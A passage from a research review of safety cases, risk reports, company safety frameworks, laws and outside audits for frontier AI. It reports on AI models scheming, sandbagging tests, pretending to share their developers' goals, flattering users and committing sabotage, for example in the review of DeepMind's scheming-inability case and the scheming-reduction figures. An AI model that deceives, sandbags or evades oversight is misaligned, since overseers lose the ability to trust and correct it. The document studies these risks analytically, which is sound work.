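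This charge holds for the period before release. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on deployment decisions, as did Goemans and colleagues in their cyber template. Both papers also cover what happens after release. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to withdraw certification if it does not. But a developer that first tests its argument after training has already spent most of the money and is under the most pressure to find the argument convincing.

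Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it splits up a process whose stages affect one another. This seems less of a problem, since British nuclear operators also revise their safety cases from stage to stage. Their stronger objection is to the paper's implication that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters even more when a system is more capable and opaque. Mylius's hazard analysis supports this view, since several of the causes Mylius found for a late shutdown lay in the company and would remain however capable the agent became.

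Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. They took a British defence standard to mean that a developer can stop testing once it has made one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing its equipment until retiring it. They suspect that Bowen and colleagues picked up the misreading from the AI literature.

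Feakins and colleagues make a more technical criticism of the cyber template. They correctly point out that a claim about new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, whereas the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation calls for an argument linking the two. Goemans and colleagues support that claim with the developer's plans for monitoring, revision and emergencies. Their text explains why they chose these plans, but the structure has no step that connects them to the claim.

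The missing step is roughly that the developer can detect and stop a new attack before it does unacceptable harm. This is the doubtful part of the argument, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge by listing the speed of an attack as a defeater, a doubt that could undermine the claim. Leaving out this step would not mislead a careful reader of a short template, but such an omission could hide a lot in a case with hundreds of claims. The omission breaks the rules of CAE more than those of safety cases in general. GSN allows evidence directly under a goal, and the York example described below, which uses GSN, places it there.

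The objection to "risk cases", which Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to read alongside safety cases, is weaker. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues described that original purpose correctly but proposed something different, a competing document written by outside experts. Under the original recommendation, which Haddon-Cave (2017) restated in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the ministry would keep the safety case but bring it in-house and rename it, to make clear that it is about managing risk and does not assume safety. The ministry's rejection of that idea is little evidence against the proposal from Clymer and colleagues. Assurance engineers have a close equivalent of that proposal,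 the counter-case, which DeepMind's reviewers used.

Clymer and colleagues had suggested turning safety cases into "hard standards" where "appropriate". Feakins and colleagues also object to this proposal, since safety cases are supposed to leave developers free to choose how to make a system safe. However, they would like industry standards for particular hazards, so the two groups are closer than the criticism implies.

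### What York proposes instead

In the York approach, the argument comes out of risk management that starts before development. The developer lists the hazards, eliminates those it can, and reduces the others by making them less likely or less harmful. It records all this in a hazard log, which it keeps up to date. In Mylius's scenario, in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research, one entry might look like this:

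| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The agent sends sensitive data to outsiders |
| Cause | Research managers overrule the security team, so the shutdown comes too late |
| Control | The security team can shut the agent down on its own authority |
| Evidence | Records of rehearsed shutdowns |
| Residual risk | Data leaks before anyone notices |
| Risk owner | The executive who accepted the residual risk, with the date |

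The AI papers mostly lack the last two rows. Residual risk is whatever remains after the controls, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more controls. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, used a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains is a residual risk. A control can also create a new risk, which the log should record as well. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes harmful answers rarer but can teach it to flatter users.

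Feakins and colleagues note that if the severity of human extinction is infinite, even a tiny probability of it gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the ALARP principle helps, since it lets a developer stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is hard to see how, because if the possible harm is infinite, the cost of reducing its probability is never grossly disproportionate, even if that means not building the system at all. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the harm.

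They also drew an example of a safety argument in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that, the argument considers two hazardous events, one in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals and one in which it has capabilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction. For each event, it gives evidence for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Covering all three stages addresses the complaint about timing. However, the evidence comes from published research on various models, so the example shows what an argument could look like, not that any particular system is safe. A developer would still have to find evidence that its own controls work, the difficulty that had led AISI to write sketches.

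A year earlier, Habli and six colleagues had proposed a broader template, the BIG argument, which covers both narrow AI and frontier models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it weighs safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it connects technical evidence with social and ethical evidence, and grounded because it follows established principles, such as judging a system in its context and matching effort to risk.

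This is much broader than the AI papers, most of which cover only catastrophes. A hospital that wants to use a chatbot needs the breadth, because its patients are more likely to be harmed by bad advice or a privacy breach than by a catastrophe. The breadth is a drawback for a developer worried about rare disasters, since the most important hazard can be hard to find in a document that covers everything.

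### A review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports an outside review by six people, including Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

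The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then built their own model of the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, and searched every step of the argument for defeaters. They attached each defeater to the claim it threatens. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer must either answer a defeater or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

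They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that a model may act too fast for human overseers, and that it had compared the model with very few people. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Academic papers commonly list their limitations without answering them, but a safety case needs to answer each one.

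The most important defeaters concern DeepMind's theory that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm by scheming, because ordinary oversight already stops less skilled people from doing such harm. The reviewers looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed, and highlighted two:

- **Knight Capital.** On 1 August 2012 the trading firm installed faulty software, which sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.
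- **CrowdStrike.** On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

In both the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents, one bad change reached an important system without anyone having to hide it, and the usual checks did not stop it. These accidents show that checks can miss a harmful change, and a deliberate one could look just like a mistake, but they do not show that a saboteur would have succeeded. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fall short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike meets the threshold, so it is enough on its own to counter a claim that such harm cannot happen.

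The reviewers also had reservations about the tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests followed the same pattern, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests really informative. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on such tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in actual use.

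Better tests would not remove the problem. According to the reviewers, engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm fails with a probability of around one in a billion. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes in a row, so showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion. No developer can run that many realistic tests of a model, so a safety case at this level also needs other evidence, such as how the company controls changes to the model and who can veto a release.

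### What the reviewers could not see

The reviewers worked mainly from published documents. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not publish a hazard log, targets for reducing risk or an estimate of residual risk with the paper, though it may have had them.

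DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case either. In another paper it had said that society should decide which harms count as severe, which is close to what critics of AI companies have asked for. The reviewers objected that nobody can check a claim whose central term is undefined. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can state which harms its argument covers and still let someone else decide how much risk is acceptable.

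It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it mainly as research. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. If the case was research, several of their complaints are that it lacks things few research papers contain. They praised it as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

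It is hard to say how much of this was due to Assurance 2.0. The team had already raised many of the main concerns when they first read the case, a week after studying the method, and the more experienced members spotted more of them. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, and one reviewer had helped invent it. The review does show that a small outside team can find serious gaps from public documents alone.

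### Putting a number on confidence

Stephen Barrett, who led the review, had also led a 2025 paper on how confident a developer should be in a safety case. The paper applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put meaningful numbers on that confidence, but thought trying could improve the safety case.

DeepMind's argument shows why it might. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that severe harm through scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness. The reviewer is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 70% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 97%. The probability that the whole argument holds is then 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%.

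Even perfect tests would raise the total only to 80%. If further research made the reviewer 95% sure of the theory, the total would rise to about 92%, so the next month of work should go into the theory. The two sets of tests could also share a weakness. If the model deliberately did badly in both, both results would be wrong, and in the worst case the 97% would fall to 90% and the total to 72%.

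All of these inputs are guesses, and the review team had the same problem. Two members tried to weigh the evidence using confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail it half the time, a failure favours the claim that the model lacks stealth by almost two to one. If a stealthy model would fail it 80% of the time, perhaps because it is bad at planning, the ratio is only about 1.2 to one. Nobody knows which figure is right. The two members found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but its outputs "were not directly useful". The team reported its judgments in words such as "moderate" and "weak".

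### Paper safety

A safety case can satisfy every rule of notation and still be worthless. The Nimrod Review, published in 2009 after an RAF aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, is the best-known account of how this happens. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the aircraft's safety case "paper safety". The original manufacturers took four years to write it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, with some 40% of the risks still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

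The review listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote the cases at great length in language that few people could follow, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. Safety cases also tended to be self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe rather than ask what might make it unsafe. Few of these complaints were new. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard several, including from a railway inspector who called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective".

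Haddon-Cave also warned about GSN. He had seen diagrams that were yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort. He shared the concerns of two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who held that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". The top goal of the 2026 York example, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, is closer to the wording they advised against.

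AI developers mostly write their own safety cases, so they avoid the outsourcing problem, but self-fulfilling arguments are at least as tempting for them. Length could also become a problem. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct and "document-lite", whereas DeepMind's reviewers asked for several more documents, including a system model, a hazard log and a test plan. Each request is reasonable, but offshore safety cases are 400 to 800 pages long, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

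Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Like the defence of the three lines model, this argument lets supporters blame any failure on poor use. It would be more convincing with data on how often organisations use safety cases properly.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed that companies instead publish a report collecting all the important evidence about their current and near-future catastrophic risk. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and risks the company cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report, including anything the company removed before publication. The report would not have to conclude that the risk is high or low.

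Greenblatt's main worry is that researchers who write a safety case will look for reasons to think the model is safe, because their task is to argue that it is. This pressure is worse if the company will release the model anyway, which Greenblatt considers very likely. Haddon-Cave had made the same complaint about self-fulfilling arguments. A reader doubted that the name of the document would make much difference, since a company that wants to hide a danger can leave it out of a risk report too.

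Greenblatt himself raised the strongest objection, which concerns the burden of proof. A lack of evidence counts against the developer in a safety case, because the developer has failed to show that the model is safe, but in a risk report it can look like good news, and a company can produce it by not looking hard. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that "this safety case is poor" would alarm anyone enough to stop a release. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, with criticism alongside it.

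Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is criticising the AI version of the method, and that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, much as a risk report would. That is true of the method as York describes it, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of safety cases, and its authors still missed the fatal hazard.

Other researchers are just as divided. One anonymous researcher thought that because developers want to release potentially unsafe AI, they should have to argue that it is safe enough. Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood Research, thought the field spends too much time on scenarios in which companies would make serious sacrifices for safety.

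Joshua Clymer, who led the first proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI, now expects most of their value to come from helping researchers think more clearly. Working on them had made him consider faults too rare to show up in tests but common enough to matter once millions of people use a model. For the near term he prefers risk reports, because they take less work and are more politically feasible. He also advised people in the United States to say "risk assessment" instead of "safety case", a term associated with slow European regulation.

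## What companies and legislators adopted, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have had to choose between these documents in practice. Anthropic publishes risk reports, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI have kept the term "safety case". Each company describes its general approach in a frontier safety framework, and all three have changed theirs considerably since the first version:

| Company | First version | Version in late 2026 | Largest changes |
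| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Added risk reports and outside review, and gave up the promise to meet its safety standard whatever competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Updated in September 2026 | Added manipulation to the list of dangers, and "tracked" levels below some of the critical ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 (April 2025), with a rewrite under way in August 2026 | Added misalignment inside the company, and dropped mass manipulation |

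### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and required specific safeguards at each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

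Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February 2026, mostly replaced the levels with arguments that a developer should be able to make. The policy, now at version 3.4, lists four dangers and describes the argument for each. For misaligned AI, the developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. At first this argument can rely on what the models cannot do. Later it will probably need monitoring, restrictions inside the company, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. Clymer and colleagues had put inability, control and trustworthiness in much the same order.

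Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case even more closely. Its section on misalignment supports a core argument with eight numbered claims, some with their own subclaims. One of the eight is that the company's list of threats is sufficient, which a safety case would also have to show. Anthropic expresses its confidence with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", much as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did after failing to get useful numbers.

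But the strong argument is only a recommendation for the whole industry, which the policy separates from Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it does commit to delaying its work until it has a strong argument.

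This reasoning is coherent, but a nuclear operator cannot excuse a weak safety case by pointing to a worse plant elsewhere. Operators can accept that duty because the regulator imposes it on all of them. Anthropic's policy similarly concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

Others see the change as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

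### Safety cases at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's framework borrows more directly from safety engineering. Version 2, from February 2025, required the company to review a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. The September 2025 version extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research.

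Google's public *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins its discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with threat modelling, then gives test results at the critical and tracked levels, outside testing and a conclusion. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests or did badly on purpose, one of the defeaters in the cyber template. The topics are ordered more like a test report than the top-down argument of a safety case, although a company can leave a fuller argument unpublished.

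OpenAI was slower to adopt safety cases in its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment inside the company. It criticizes the sections on safeguards for saying almost nothing about how sure the company has to be that they work, which is the question a safety case is supposed to settle.

In September 2026 OpenAI went much further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

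The explicit reference to those industries documents the borrowing. OpenAI would have to produce the argument during training, which partly addresses the York engineers' complaint that AI developers write it after building the system. So far these are early guidelines, and OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify them.

### Acceptable risk and the list of dangers

Anthropic's policy mostly uses phrases such as "significantly more likely" rather than the probability and severity that Guide 51 calls for. It does give numbers for judging when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, which would cross one of the policy's thresholds. One test is whether progress has doubled in speed. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled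 in speed if an 81-fold gain arrives in one year.

That number measures how fast capabilities are growing, not how likely a catastrophe must be for Anthropic to consider the risk too high.

The frameworks also differ on which dangers they cover. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Either company could be right, since their products and other policies differ. But if they published their hazard analyses, outsiders could see why two developers of similar chatbots reached opposite conclusions.

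Both Google and Anthropic use the term "threat modelling", which comes from computer security and means systematically working out who or what might cause harm and by what route. Anthropic's version examines specific pathways to catastrophe. Threat modelling differs from STPA, which starts from the commands within an organisation. Someone who starts from threats can easily miss a manager who overrules the security team, because the manager is not an adversary.

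*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the September 2026 update to Google's framework added tracked levels below its limits for weapons and misalignment. These levels work like engineering alarms that go off before a limit is reached. The early warning is useful for arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, since these become less reliable as the model approaches a limit.

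Models have begun to reach the upper thresholds too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Safeguards at this level use a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI needs to explain every change because it is revising its limits just as its models reach them.

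### Oversight inside the companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer also interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, proposes changes to it, and oversees its implementation. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk report is adequate, and the board sees the report afterwards. The board has to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

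In the three lines model, the officer's job combines the second line with part of the first, because the officer helps make the decisions that a second line is supposed to challenge. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff report violations anonymously to someone who does not answer to the officer.

The closest equivalent to a third line is a yearly review by an outside firm or group, which Anthropic says checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Haddon-Cave had criticised audits of military safety cases for the same limitation. Anthropic leaves the assessment of substance to the external reviewers of its risk reports.

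Two other companies reorganised safety teams in 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles the company's relations with governments. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose access and independence. A team in global affairs is less likely to be too close to the researchers, a weakness Schuett had discussed, but it may see less of their work.

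### Scoring the frameworks against older industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to turn the practice of other industries into a standard for these documents. It combines methods from nuclear power, aviation and banking with those that AI companies already use. The framework has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

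In the second part, which contains the main technical idea, a company first states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. It then picks a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level.

Suppose a company will accept at most 0.01 cyberattacks a year that use its model and cause $500 million of damage. It estimates that criminals would make 200 serious attempts a year with a model that completes 20 of 50 hacking tasks, and that 1 in 1,000 would succeed. Without safeguards, the company would expect 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 such attacks a year, 20 times its limit. The safeguards must stop 95% of attempts, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the company cannot achieve this, it has to pause.

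The policy in the earlier hacking example also had a threshold, but nobody had explained why it was 20 tasks. Here an outsider can dispute the 200 attempts or the success rate and see how the answer changes. The 95% is the weak point because tests cannot easily establish how often safeguards will stop attackers who share successful methods with each other.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used the framework to score twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic did best with 34% and Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

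| Part | Median | Best existing commitments combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance, which companies could most easily copy from elsewhere because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because the methods for frontier AI are still being developed.

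Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Measures against loss of control were often just research plans. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies qualified important promises with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

The exact percentages warrant caution. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, as did several of the people who wrote the framework they used as a benchmark, and SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve documents scored. The study measured only whether a commitment was present on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Scoring also took judgment, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, which makes the scores easy to challenge.

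The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy. That version's outside review might raise Anthropic's score, and its loss of unilateral commitments might lower it. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had compared the frameworks with international standards two months before Stelling and colleagues' study, so by the end of 2025 companies had more than one guide to what specialists in the older disciplines would expect of them.

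The study itself is a well-documented case of earlier research being adopted. Many of its criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, and it cites the risk management literature throughout. The companies' low scores suggest that they had adopted much less of this research in their frameworks.

### The frameworks become law

From 2025, legislators began to require the documents that companies had been writing voluntarily. The measures differ in what they demand and in how clearly anyone can trace them to the research:

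| Measure | Main requirement | Closest kind of regulation | Link to the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Framework, model reports and assigned risk duties | Management-based | Documented: researchers helped lead the drafting |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | Management-based, with disclosure | Documented: the governor's office credited an expert report |
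| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | Management-based, with disclosure | Indirect, through company frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Management-based, with outside checks | Resemblance |
| US federal access scheme | Government access before release | Voluntary, but close to approval in practice | Resemblance |

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter divides responsibility for these risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Oversight is the board's job, and the other three correspond closely to the three lines of defence. A signatory also gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under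 what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop being valid. The explanation corresponds to the argument in a safety case, and the conditions correspond to the argument's defeaters.

The link to the research is through people as well as wording. The European Commission appointed Markus Anderljung, lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", as a vice-chair of the drafting group on internal risk management. Marta Ziosi, lead author of "Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management", was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. People who had studied the older methods therefore helped lead the drafting, though this doesn't prove that a particular clause came from a particular paper.

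SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, including for models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

California's law is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no public body has to approve each company's framework. A company that promises 100 attempts per test therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by promising "appropriate" testing. The law also provides no penalty heavier than a fine, such as suspending a model, and a million dollars matters little to a company that spends billions on computing.

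Some companies have responded by writing a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a compliance framework, which, according to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticizes for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it, like version 3 of the policy, as a matter of flexibility. Keeping the documents separate is understandable, since a company may otherwise avoid ambitious goals for fear of fines, but it also means that governments may be unable to enforce the most demanding promises.

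The governor's office presented SB 53 as building on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which draws lessons from the oil and tobacco industries. This is the clearest case of a comparison with other industries influencing a US law. Companies also influenced it. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version, and GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Management-based regulation normally starts with a legal duty to write a plan, but in this case companies wrote their frameworks before the laws required them.

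New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Coglianese and Crum had also suggested outside audits, but this overlap is not evidence that legislators read their work.

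Under the voluntary federal scheme in the June 2026 executive order, companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

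If so, it lacks most of what Carpenter and Ezell meant by approval regulation. A drug company knows what kind of trial the FDA expects, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

### Auditors from outside

In January 2026, a group of 48 people proposed how to create the auditors needed under laws that require audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. Brundage had already called for third-party audits in 2020. The 2026 group includes lawyers, insurers and someone from UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products.

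Much of the institutional design came from finance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. An appendix covers the risks of letting a company pay its own auditor, the arrangement that failed with credit ratings before 2008.

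Other parts of Brundage and colleagues' proposal are closer to safety engineering. They argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because interactions among models, hardware and governance can cause harm even if the company never releases the model. This is consistent with Leveson's view. The proposal also calls for auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and for the finding to expire when any of those assumptions stops being true.

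Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can trust an audit. The levels are graded like the safety integrity levels that engineers use, but those limit how often a safety function may fail. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

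The evaluation group METR has gone furthest in trying this out. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR saw an unredacted draft of the report and agreed with the claim.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its models, that the risk of those models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

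An assurance engineer would review a safety case the same way, asking separately whether a claim is true and whether the argument establishes it. The distinction matters because Anthropic had to decide before the later evidence was available. A company that keeps reaching correct conclusions from poor evidence will eventually reach a wrong one, and the risk will not have been visible in its earlier record.

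In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and pointed to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. It also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

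The borrowing from banking is documented, but it leaves out the supervisor's legal powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties, but Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably require it to decline the work. Rules that strict would be hard to apply today, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. The lack of authority is the stronger objection, since a larger pool of evaluators would not fix it.

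The terms of METR's reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

A second review of the same report appeared in November and drew on much more confidential data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

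This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that METR and Anthropic may disagree about the threshold, but cannot see enough to judge who is right. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

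## Citations, co-authorship and research agendas, 2018 to 2026

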